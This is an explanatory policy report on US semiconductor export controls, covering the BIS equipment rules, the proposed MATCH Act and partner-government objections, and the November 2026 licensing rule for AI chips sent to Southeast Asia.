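BIS also controls what "US persons" do, even when the goods involved contain nothing American. The term includes US citizens, permanent residents and US companies. The rule applies only to goods outside the EAR, so it covers goods that the rules on parts and technology do not.

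The licence requirement for supporting advanced chip production in China began with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It now covers people who authorise a shipment, deliver it or service the equipment. They need a licence if they know the goods will go to a Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips. For chipmaking equipment and related items, they may need one even if they don't know how advanced the plant's chips are. BIS normally reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

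The rule has a large exemption for Americans who work for companies in partner countries. Under eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, as it stood in August 2026, an individual American is exempt when working for a company based in the United States or in one of the partner countries that BIS lists, unless a Chinese company owns most of the employer. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are on those lists. An American engineer employed by ASML can therefore service an immersion machine at an advanced Chinese fab without a licence under this rule, although American spare parts may still need one.

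The exemption covers only individuals, so the rule still binds Lam Research and other US companies. They therefore stopped servicing advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML could continue. The rule now mainly affects US companies and Americans who work for Chinese chipmakers, and gives the United States little control over the staff of partner firms.

### The equipment rules of December 2024

By late 2024, BIS had found that Chinese companies were still buying chipmaking equipment made abroad with US technology. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) created two new versions of the foreign direct product rule to stop this. BIS argued that equipment already restricted when it came from the United States should also be restricted when it came from elsewhere, if it depended on US technology.

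One version applies to whole countries, regardless of the buyer. It covers the equipment that BIS considers most important for making advanced chips, when the exporter knows the equipment is going to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The other version applies to particular buyers and is known as the Footnote 5 rule, after a marker on the Entity List. It covers a wider range of equipment, including less advanced machines and specially designed parts. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports that BIS added 140 entities to the list that day but gave the Footnote 5 marker to only 16 entities, nine new and seven already listed.

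Both versions go further than earlier ones because they can cover a machine because of one chip inside it. Suppose a South Korean company builds a wafer-cleaning machine entirely from its own designs, with a control chip from a Taiwanese foundry. The foundry uses an American etching tool, so the chip depends on US technology, and the machine meets the technology test because it contains that chip. The machine falls under US law if its type is on the list of covered equipment and the buyer is a Footnote 5 company.

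BIS made this easier to apply by presuming that any chip was made with at least one relevant US tool. An exporter that finds a chip in a covered machine must treat it as a warning sign and resolve that concern before shipping. BIS also removed the de minimis allowance for covered equipment that contains a US-origin chip, so a low share of American content no longer exempts such a machine.

Under the Footnote 5 rule, BIS's general policy is to review a licence application case by case if a foreign product that does not need a licence performs the same function, since a refusal might only shift the sale to another supplier.

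BIS amended and clarified parts of these rules in January 2025 (BIS, 2025). By April 2026, the Footnote 5 rule also covered plants in China that make advanced logic chips or DRAM, the main type of working memory, even if the company was not on the Entity List. Hamamoto found 16 Footnote 5 entries still on the list in October 2026.

### Which partners are exempt

The equipment rules exempt some partners but not others. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 exempt countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and most other EU members. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not on the list. Hamamoto checked the regulations in October 2026 and also found 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

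| Company's home and place of shipment | Countrywide equipment rule | Footnote 5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Japan or Germany | Exempt | Exempt |
| South Korea | Applies unless South Korea has equivalent controls | Applies to a limited group of machines, including some immersion DUV models, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Taiwan, Singapore or Israel | Applies unless the country has equivalent controls | Applies to the full range of covered equipment |

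The table combines the current country list with the licence requirements that BIS described in December 2024. It applies only if no Chinese company owns the exporter. Whether a firm needs a licence also depends on where it ships from. ASML and Tokyo Electron are exempt when they ship from their home countries, but may need a US licence to send the same machine from a site in Singapore.

The exemptions apply only to the equipment rules. A Japanese company still needs a US licence to sell Huawei any goods that fall under the Huawei version of the rule.

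BIS said it exempted the 33 countries from the Footnote 5 rule because their governments belong to international export control groups such as Wassenaar and "have the authority to control key SME items of concern" (SME means semiconductor manufacturing equipment). A government can meet both conditions without having used that authority. South Korea is also a Wassenaar member and had gained the power to adopt additional controls four months earlier, so these reasons do not explain its absence from the list. BIS also cited US national security and foreign policy interests, which gives it wide discretion over which countries to exempt.

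### The exemption as an incentive

A country outside the list can gain an exemption from the countrywide rule by adopting equivalent controls. To meet BIS's definition of "equivalent", the country must put the equipment on its own control list and apply the same licence review policy as the United States. A government that requires a licence but readily grants it would not qualify. The earlier rule for immersion machines required only that the country list the machine.

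If South Korea adopted equivalent controls on a deposition machine that one of its companies makes, the company would no longer need an American licence to ship it from South Korea to China. It would apply only to its own government, which would probably still refuse the sale because it would have to follow the same review policy. South Korean officials would gain the power to decide, and the company would avoid the risk of an American penalty.

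That is a modest reward, but the added cost to South Korea may also be small. If US law already prevents the sale, a matching national control takes little further revenue from the company. The incentive is weaker if the company doubts that BIS would detect a breach, since a national control might then cost it a sale it could otherwise have made. It is also weaker because the regulation does not name the countries that qualify, so a company that is unsure has to ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

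The Netherlands, Japan and Germany, however, are exempt whether or not their controls are equivalent, so this rule gives them no reason to tighten their licence policies unless they fear losing the exemption. BIS could remove them from the list. A June 2026 version of the MATCH Act would have ended exemptions for countries that failed to align, and would also have covered machines with any controlled US content (Baumgartner, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

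Under its controls on Russia, the United States exempted countries from several requirements if they committed to substantially similar controls under their own laws. Japan has had a full exemption since March 2022. The exemptions for chipmaking equipment gave the Netherlands and Japan a similar benefit without requiring full alignment. This probably made the rules easier for both governments to accept, but it also left open some of the gaps the United States wanted to close.

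### Why enforcement is difficult

BIS can claim authority over almost any modern chipmaking machine, but it has to prove the facts in each case. In a de minimis case, it needs to know which parts are American and how they are classified and priced. Under the foreign direct product rule, it may need to trace a chip back to the factory that made it and identify the tools used there. The manufacturer and its suppliers, many of them outside the United States, hold most of this information.

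The presumption about chips shifts much of this work to the exporter. BIS also offers a model certificate that a supplier can use to state that its product would fall under US law if it went to a covered buyer or destination. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not accept it as a complete check. A company that cannot establish where every chip came from may turn down a lawful sale out of caution, or carelessly ship the machine and risk an investigation.

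US investigators also need help from partner governments, because they have no authority of their own to search a Dutch factory or compel a South Korean supplier to hand over documents. That help depends on both the partner's enforcement capacity and its willingness to act, which Allen and Goldston treat as separate problems. A government that considers the US claim of jurisdiction illegitimate has little reason to spend resources enforcing it, even if it shares US concerns about Chinese chips.

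The United States has more leverage over large companies than over small ones. ASML and Tokyo Electron have American customers, suppliers and staff, so a fine or the loss of access to US goods could hurt them badly. They are likely to comply even if their own governments don't investigate. A small parts maker with no American business has less to lose and is harder for US officials to find.

Listed companies can also buy through other companies. In September 2025, BIS extended the Footnote 5 rule and similar rules to companies that listed entities own by 50 percent or more, but it later suspended the change. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the US and Chinese governments have announced that it will continue until 10 January 2027. While it lasts, a listed company can avoid the rules by using an unlisted subsidiary, although a seller that knows the goods are meant for the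 listed parent is still bound.

US jurisdiction also gives manufacturers a reason to remove American parts. Under a 25 percent threshold, the company in the invented example could double its American content to €12 million and stay outside the rule. Under a zero threshold, replacing half of its American parts would not help, so it would have to replace them all or accept US control. A stricter threshold therefore makes the rule harder to avoid but gives manufacturers more reason to redesign their products completely.

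For now, the foreign direct product rule limits the reward for replacing American parts. A manufacturer that replaced them all would still have to find chips made without US technology, and few if any suppliers can offer them. This makes the rule more durable than a test based on American content alone. Its strength depends on US tools remaining common in the world's fabs, so China and any partner firm that wants to escape US control have a reason to support alternatives to those tools.

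## The MATCH Act and its deadline for partner governments

BIS already claims authority over much of the chipmaking equipment made abroad, but its equipment rules exempt Dutch, Japanese and German exporters even where their governments' controls are weaker than US controls. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would end that arrangement. US officials would first negotiate with partner governments. If a partner had not matched US controls by a fixed date, the Commerce Department would have to impose them on that country's exports to China.

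Congress had not passed the MATCH Act as of 9 December 2026. A senior House Republican had released the annual defence bill, which included the Act, on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote on the bill that week. The Senate would also have to pass the bill, and the president would have to sign it, before any deadline started to run.

### The versions and their deadlines

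The original bill, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), gave partner governments 150 days from enactment. Within weeks, in April, the Washington Republican Michael Baumgartner offered a replacement text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which allows 240 days. His June amendment to the defence bill also allows 240 days. Press reports have continued to give the figure as 150.

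| | Original bill (drafted 27 March) | House substitute (20 April) | Baumgartner's defence bill amendment (16 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of key equipment and factories | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Account to Congress of the diplomacy | Briefing at 90 days | Report at 120 days | Report at 120 days |
| Deadline for partner governments | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 60 days |
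| Longest possible wait | 240 days | 300 days | 300 days |
| Policy on licence applications | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The longest wait under the original bill thus became the standard deadline in the later ones. The change matters because partner governments need time to write rules. After their understanding with Washington in January 2023, Japan took about six months to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands about seven. Both would have missed a 150-day deadline and met a 240-day one, but those months are counted from after they had agreed on what to control.

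In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two other measures on chip exports to the defence bill. China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its own version of the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier in protest against the war in Iran. The July vote therefore left the outcome for ASML and Tokyo Electron undecided, and the House has to vote again on the text released in December.

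That text, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is more than 4,000 pages long. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that its version of the MATCH Act is softer than the original. It would still require a ban on the use of US technology in several critical tools that companies are now allowed to export to China. Their article gives no deadline. The 240 days in the June amendment are a better guide to the deadline than the 150 days in the original bill, but the December provision may differ from both.

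If the June version became law on 31 December 2026, for example, partner governments would have until 28 August 2027, or until 27 October with the full extension.

### From the first review to US controls

Under the June amendment, BIS and the State Department, together with the Defense and Energy departments, would have 90 days to identify the equipment and factories that need controls. They would have to consult partner governments, a duty that Baumgartner added in June. A machine or component counts as a "key chokepoint" if US law covers it, or could be extended to cover it, and if no country of concern makes anything comparable in high volume. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the secretary of state can add others under US arms embargoes.

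The comparison with Chinese products limits the damage to partner firms, because ASML or Tokyo Electron would lose sales from a ban on machines that Chinese companies already make well, while China would be denied little. But officials could not shorten the list freely, because it must include the equipment in several existing entries on the US control list. They would also have to assess certain components, including DUV light sources, optics, lasers and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place, and explain any omissions to Congress.

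The original bill covered every immersion DUV machine regardless of overlay, the measure of alignment accuracy that Dutch rules use to separate newer models from older ones. Later versions rely on control list entries instead and drop one technical limit from the entry for less advanced lithography machines. They would probably still cover most or all immersion machines. Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026) reports that the US restrictions would affect exports of ASML's less modern machines.

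The list of factories would include Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips and the plants of every Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment. It would also include plants belonging to SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC if US controls already restrict those companies. The original bill was much broader. It named 15 Chinese companies and covered any factory that a restricted company had ever owned, as well as any factory whose owners had a joint venture or research agreement with such a company. Read literally, this wording could have included a factory in a partner country.

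Diplomacy would begin on the day of enactment, before officials had finished the list. They would seek two controls from each partner government:

- a countrywide control on key equipment, with a presumption of denial and a licence requirement for servicing;
- a licence requirement for anything within reach of US law that is going to a key factory, also with a presumption of denial, and for servicing there.

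By day 120 the agencies would have to tell Congress which governments had not adopted these controls, what further incentives might persuade them, and what the United States could do instead. Partners that adopt the controls would avoid the US controls that would otherwise follow, but the amendment offers them no other reward, such as money or market access.

By day 240 the agencies would have to certify that every partner country making key equipment has matching controls in force, or send Congress a list of those that do not. Components count as equipment, so Germany would need to adopt matching controls if officials listed the optics that Zeiss makes.

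The commerce secretary could extend the deadline once, but only after certifying that a partner government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards full alignment and that the delay served US national security despite the risk of Chinese stockpiling. The secretary could not use the extension to let a partner keep weaker controls.

Without certification, the Commerce Department would have to apply countrywide controls to key equipment from the countries on the list. It could end their exemptions from the existing equipment rules, claim jurisdiction over the machines directly, or restrict what companies may do with American components. For example, ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes DUV light sources in California, and the department could let Cymer ship them to the Netherlands only for machines that will not go to China. Restricting a component made in the United States is much easier than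 tracing every chip inside a finished machine.

BIS would also write to the chief executives of the equipment makers, setting out the new rules and the penalties for breaking them. A company that had received this letter would find it hard to claim it didn't know the rules. It would also have little recourse in American courts, because an existing law exempts export control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, and the amendment extends that law to these controls.

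If a partner government adopted its own controls, the agencies could lift the US controls for that country, but would not have to. If the partner later weakened its controls, even just by granting licences too readily, the agencies would have to restore the US controls within 60 days of finding that it had done so. The procedure would expire after five years.

### What counts as the "same practical effect"

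Partner governments could meet the deadline with controls that differ from the American ones in form but have the "same practical effect". The drafts use this phrase throughout but don't include it in their lists of definitions. It seems to let partners choose their legal method but leave them very little freedom over results. For example, the Netherlands could formally keep its "country-neutral" policy as long as officials refused nearly all applications to export to China.

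If a Chinese foundry orders an NXT:1980i for a plant that makes only older, 28-nanometre chips, Dutch officials can now judge the application on its merits and grant it. A countrywide control would require them to presume refusal. The Dutch control list already covers the machine, so nearly all of the change would be in licensing policy, which ministers can alter quickly.

Controls on factories would be much harder to match. They apply to any item that US law reaches or could be made to reach, which may include pumps, spare parts and other goods that no partner has on its control list. EU governments have no export control list of companies and few powers over unlisted goods. A Dutch minister who wanted to comply would need a new legal power or a much broader reading of the existing ones. The Netherlands could end up on the list because it lacks the necessary law, and the amendment's only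 allowance for this is the 60-day extension.

Japan would face a similar problem, because its powers over named companies and over services are tied to weapons of mass destruction. Its equipment controls also name no country and carry no presumption of denial. Japan could keep this wording under the MATCH Act, but its officials could no longer decide applications to export to China case by case.

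### Servicing, American content and foreign-owned factories

The MATCH Act would close the gap that lets ASML's engineers, but not Lam Research's, work in advanced Chinese fabs. Its definition of servicing covers in-person and remote work, including installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and maintenance advice. The original bill required officials to refuse all such work at the listed factories. The later versions require a licence but do not presume denial, so BIS could approve some repairs. Partner and US officials would have to review applications by the same standard.

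US law is hard to apply to Dutch engineers who carry no American parts. The amendment cites an existing rule, General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to service an item covered by US law if they know it was part of an export violation. If BIS claimed jurisdiction over an immersion machine and ASML shipped it to China anyway, repairing it could be a further offence. It is less clear how the rule would cover machines that ASML delivered lawfully years ago, which make up most of those that now need repairs.

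The servicing requirement is also worded more broadly than the rules on sales. Countrywide controls would apply to equipment exported from countries on the list, but the servicing requirement contains no such limit. Read literally, it could require Japanese engineers as well as Dutch ones to get US licences if the Netherlands refused to align. BIS might well write a narrower regulation, especially if Japan had cooperated.

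The amendment would drop the minimum threshold for US content and cover foreign products with any controlled US content, including the hypothetical €60 million machine. Removing every American part might not free the machine from the controls, because the definition also adopts BIS's presumption about chips made with US technology. The MATCH Act would let BIS apply that presumption to companies in countries that are now exempt.

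The new controls would not apply to factories in China that exist on the day of enactment, as long as a company based outside the countries of concern continues to own and operate them. This exclusion would protect Samsung's and SK Hynix's current plants in China but not any they build later, and a plant would lose its protection if a Chinese company bought it. The drafts do not specify whether a new production line at an existing site would be covered. Current US rules would still apply, so the exclusion would not restore the standing equipment permission that BIS withdrew from the two companies in 2025.

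### The case for a deadline

Baumgartner, quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, said the law would stop China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. The drafts' opening clauses add two more specific aims, to close the gaps between national controls and to ensure a "level global playing field". Backfilling is some reason for both aims, since it takes sales from American toolmakers while China still gets the machines.

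The MATCH Act includes specific provisions to keep US companies on equal terms with partner firms. The commerce secretary could not grant an extension that harmed US companies' technology leadership relative to those firms. Under another clause, nothing in the law directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that partner controls do not match in practice. This protects American toolmakers, but it could also weaken the law. If Washington found that it could not enforce a control against Dutch or Japanese companies, officials could cite this clause as a reason not to impose it on American ones.

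CNAS points out that no country wants to leave the Chinese market first. The best argument for compulsion is that a common deadline could solve this problem, since the Netherlands and Japan would no longer have to fear that the other would keep selling. The MATCH Act would also turn Kessler's 2025 warning that the United States might act alone into a legal duty with a deadline.

A deadline also gives Chinese buyers notice, and they stocked up in 2023 before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect. They could do so again during a wait of 240 to 300 days, and the amendment requires officials to describe steps against stockpiling only if they extend the deadline. The longer period in the later drafts is fairer to partner parliaments and ministries, but one drawback is that more machines would reach China before the controls begin.

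### European objections

The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Under the bill, the United States could forbid a shipment from the Netherlands even if the Dutch trade minister had approved it. The Netherlands could regain the decision, as it did for two older immersion lithography models in 2024, only by committing to decide as the United States would.

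On 26 November, the lower house of the Dutch parliament called on Congress not to pass the bill "in this form", the Dutch news agency ANP reported in *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026). The wording leaves room for a different version. Parliament sent a letter within days. Its main argument, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026), is that the United States risks undermining the technological advantage it wants to protect. That could happen if partner firms responded by designing American technology out of their machines, although the rule on chips would make this difficult for years.

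The European Commission and EU ministers also objected in November and December to the reach of US law beyond American borders, and argued that partners should agree on controls instead of having them imposed. ASML publicly opposed the bill. *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company fears knock-on effects across the chip industry.

These objections are mostly about who decides, and they largely fail to address the sponsors' complaint about gaps. A Dutch rule with the same effect would cost ASML the same sales whether ministers adopted it freely or under threat. The dispute is therefore about whether negotiation alone would close the gaps. Negotiation produced the 2023 controls and widened them in 2024 and 2025, a better record than the bill's supporters tend to acknowledge. But four years after the first US rules, the partners still have no general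 control on repairs by their own engineers, and the Dutch government has shown little sign of wanting one.

### Whether Washington would enforce it

Sebastian Reyn, ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, told Dutch members of parliament on 9 December that it remained to be seen whether the Trump administration would carry out the MATCH Act if it passed, according to Nieuws.nl. He said the administration would have to form its own view of how to do so, and pointed out that the Act calls for consultation with partners such as the Netherlands.

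The June text uses "shall" for most of the steps, which on its face leaves officials little choice. They would have more freedom in judging what counts as the same practical effect. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Netherlands could interpret that phrase generously and certify that Dutch controls were good enough. It could also submit the certification to Congress confidentially, which would prevent ASML's American competitors and the public from checking the reasoning.

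Recent US policy partly supports Reyn's doubts. Washington and Beijing have announced a longer suspension of the BIS rule on subsidiaries, and BIS reversed itself on Nvidia's H20 within months. Controls on ASML's machines could become part of a similar bargain with China. A partner government that had already tightened its rules to meet the deadline would then have given up sales because of a threat Washington never carried out.

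The Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to enforce the MATCH Act if Congress passes it, and to consider countermeasures.

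## Licences for AI chips sent to partner countries

Countries that mainly buy AI chips have much less bargaining power than the Netherlands, which can threaten countermeasures because American chipmakers need ASML's machines. Malaysia depends on Nvidia and AMD for the processors in its data centres. TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan, but they still fall under US law through the foreign direct product rule. The US government can therefore control the trade by requiring the seller to apply for a licence, without waiting for Malaysia to pass a matching law.

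US officials have much less control over a chip once it reaches its destination, so they need the partner government to find out who uses it, stop illegal re-exports and act against local companies that help evade the rules. Alignment on finished chips consists mostly of this enforcement work.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that sorted countries into tiers. Close partners such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could buy almost freely, while most other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced AI models.

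BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. After protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would replace the rule, but Morrison Foerster notes that it remained unclear what the replacement would look like. BIS rescinded the rule in November 2026, in the same document that introduced new licence requirements for five countries from the old middle tier. The change spares most of the countries the rule would have restricted, but it publicly marks five as smuggling risks.

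### How restricted chips serve Chinese users abroad

A Chinese company can get round the ban on chip sales in two ways. It can have a buyer in a third country order the chips and ship them to China, which breaks US law. It can also rent computing power from a foreign data centre, so the chips never enter China.

Renting computing power from AI chips abroad was legal for years. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A developer in Beijing that could not import top Nvidia chips could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia to train a model.

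The best-known allegations of physical smuggling concern Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought chips from Nvidia. A US indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The company denies wrongdoing. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that his government had received no evidence of data centre tenants illegally re-exporting chips. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

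The defence bill that contains the MATCH Act also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. If Congress passes it, Chinese companies will have more reason to rent such chips in foreign data centres or to smuggle them.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the public can still comment, until 19 January 2027. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and that the rule was "written by" them. A partner government that wants changes may therefore have to persuade more than BIS. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order, but this does not change which chips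 need a licence.

The rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, all of which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

This requirement does not apply to recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States. The exemption comes with a reporting duty, which Morrison Foerster says falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips.

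The other part applies worldwide and depends on what the chips will be used for. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review these applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. The exemption for US companies covers only the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company also needs a licence to serve large Chinese customers.

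BIS sets the threshold for a significant volume at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). It calculates a chip's TPP from its speed and the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. Running 760 H100s takes roughly one megawatt, while the largest AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts. A developer training a leading model would exceed the threshold, though a small Chinese company could stay below it.

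Several provisions make the threshold harder to avoid. BIS adds together the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several buildings. The de minimis rule does not provide an exemption either, because a US chip remains covered after a foreign company builds it into a server. A data centre that has already bought its chips must apply for a licence when it takes on a large Chinese customer.

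BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that users see on shopping sites and social media. It argues that they pose less of a security threat. The exemption leaves much ordinary Chinese business unaffected, but a customer could use the same chips for recommendations one month and for training an AI model the next. Its reliability therefore depends on how well the data centre knows what its customers are running.

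Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and a pending application is not enough. Those that continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which would limit their purchases of new chips. BIS's legal position on earlier deployments is weak, because its own published opinions had treated remote access as outside its rules. Morrison Foerster calls its statements about the legality of those deployments "contestable". The threat is still serious, because a data centre that cannot buy new chips will soon lose customers to one that can.

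### Two data centres in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company and an American company own neighbouring data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and each orders 4,000 H100s. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on who owns the data centre and who will use the chips.

| Planned customers | Malaysian-owned data centre | US-owned data centre |
|---|---|---|
| No Chinese companies | Licence needed because of the destination | No licence, but the exporter must report |
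| Chinese AI company using 500 chips (7.9 million TPP) | Licence needed because of the destination | No licence, but the exporter must report |
| Chinese AI company using 1,000 chips (15.8 million TPP) | Licence needed because of both destination and use | Licence needed because of use |
| Chinese online shop using 1,000 chips for recommendations | Licence needed because of the destination | No licence, but the exporter must report |

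The Malaysian company's order needs a licence even if all its customers are Malaysian hospitals. Even before November, a Chinese-owned data centre on the same street would have needed a licence, because the rules already covered Chinese companies' operations abroad.

Both data centres have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. This is new work for many Malaysian operators. According to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026), Malaysian rules do not require them to disclose their end users, although Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some customer information and limits their Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer. On a site with 4,000 chips, Nvidia's limit would allow Chinese customers to use about 1,960, but under the new rule the operator needs a licence once they use more than about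 760.

The Malaysian company also has to wait for BIS to decide, possibly for longer than the statutory 30 days. If it borrowed money to build the data centre, it pays interest while the building sits empty. Its American neighbour can install the chips as soon as they arrive and start signing customers. The rule therefore gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones even if BIS eventually approves every Malaysian application.

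### Foundries and packagers

Partner companies that manufacture AI chips for others may have no easy way to tell a genuine customer from one ordering on behalf of a Chinese company. A Chinese company can set up a chip designer in a third country and place its orders through that firm. TSMC made chips for Sophgo that ended up with Huawei.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. If BIS has not approved or authorised the chip's designer, one way to do this is to show that the finished chip has too few transistors for serious AI work. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* says that a chip without high-bandwidth memory must have fewer than 35 billion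 transistors if it ships in 2027, with the limit rising to 40 billion from 2029. By comparison, Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion.

The November 2026 rule removes some of these options for designers in countries where AI chips need a licence, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. Suppose a small Singapore company designs a chip for delivery in 2027, with 33 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory. Before November, a packaging company approved by BIS could have confirmed those details, and the foundry could have shipped the chip without treating it as a restricted AI chip. The foundry now has fewer ways to show that the chip isn't restricted, and if none applies to this customer, it needs a US licence.

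South Korea is not one of the five countries, but its companies may still lose business. Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms used the approved-packager route as a "fast track" for orders from designers in other countries, and they worry about how losing much of that route will affect them, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이, 2026). Orders from designers that BIS has already approved or authorised should be largely unaffected, so the damage will depend on how much work these firms do for small designers in Southeast Asia. A foundry may also turn away a legitimate start-up because checking its ownership costs more than the order is worth.

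### How partner governments have responded

BIS says it will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and threatens them with import restrictions, additional licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. It could also put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions are a particular threat to economies that depend on trade, because they could hurt exporters with no connection to AI. BIS's summary of the rule does not define "tolerate", so a government cannot be sure how much enforcement is enough.

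Well before this, in July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit for US AI chips to leave the country, after allegations of smuggling. Importing them needs no Malaysian licence. The permit rule supports US controls on re-exports but does not affect remote access, because a rented chip stays in Malaysia. On 12 November 2026 Johari said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

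Malaysia moved much faster once the United States named particular companies, and it acted without passing a law. On 10 November Johari said there was no credible evidence to justify investigating Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, three of them listed under Malaysia. The trade ministry then had its investment agency tell data centres not to host, lease space to or provide services to any of the seven, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026).

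Johari told data centres to comply with the November rule and said it would give investors "clear direction". But he also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they applied to services for third parties, as Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reported. The government planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once it had an official answer.

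Singapore's first concern was its reputation. A government spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Josephine Teo, the digital minister, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions*).

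Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help US officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Singapore is also investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). But on 12 November Singapore's authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from their US counterparts during a 2025 investigation into Megaspeed and other companies. If that is accurate, Washington is responsible for part of the enforcement gap it complains about.

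Singapore's prime minister expects the economic effects on the country to be manageable. He said most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go on to other countries, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026). Sales figures therefore exaggerate how many chips Singapore's own data centres use. They also help explain why US officials worry about the country, since goods that pass through a trading hub are harder to track.

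The United States has also used trade agreements to seek cooperation on export controls. In an agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised to cooperate with the United States on export controls and to keep its companies from undermining US controls. This promise is much broader than the permit rule of July 2025, and it links export controls to US tariffs on Malaysian goods.

On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that he would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, "subject to the existing agreements". But he would not agree to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The US condition is not in BIS's summary of the November rule,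 which covers chips arriving in Malaysia, and seems to come from separate negotiations. Anwar said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its chip and electronics industries, and mentioned a US$15 billion Google project.

### Early costs in Malaysia

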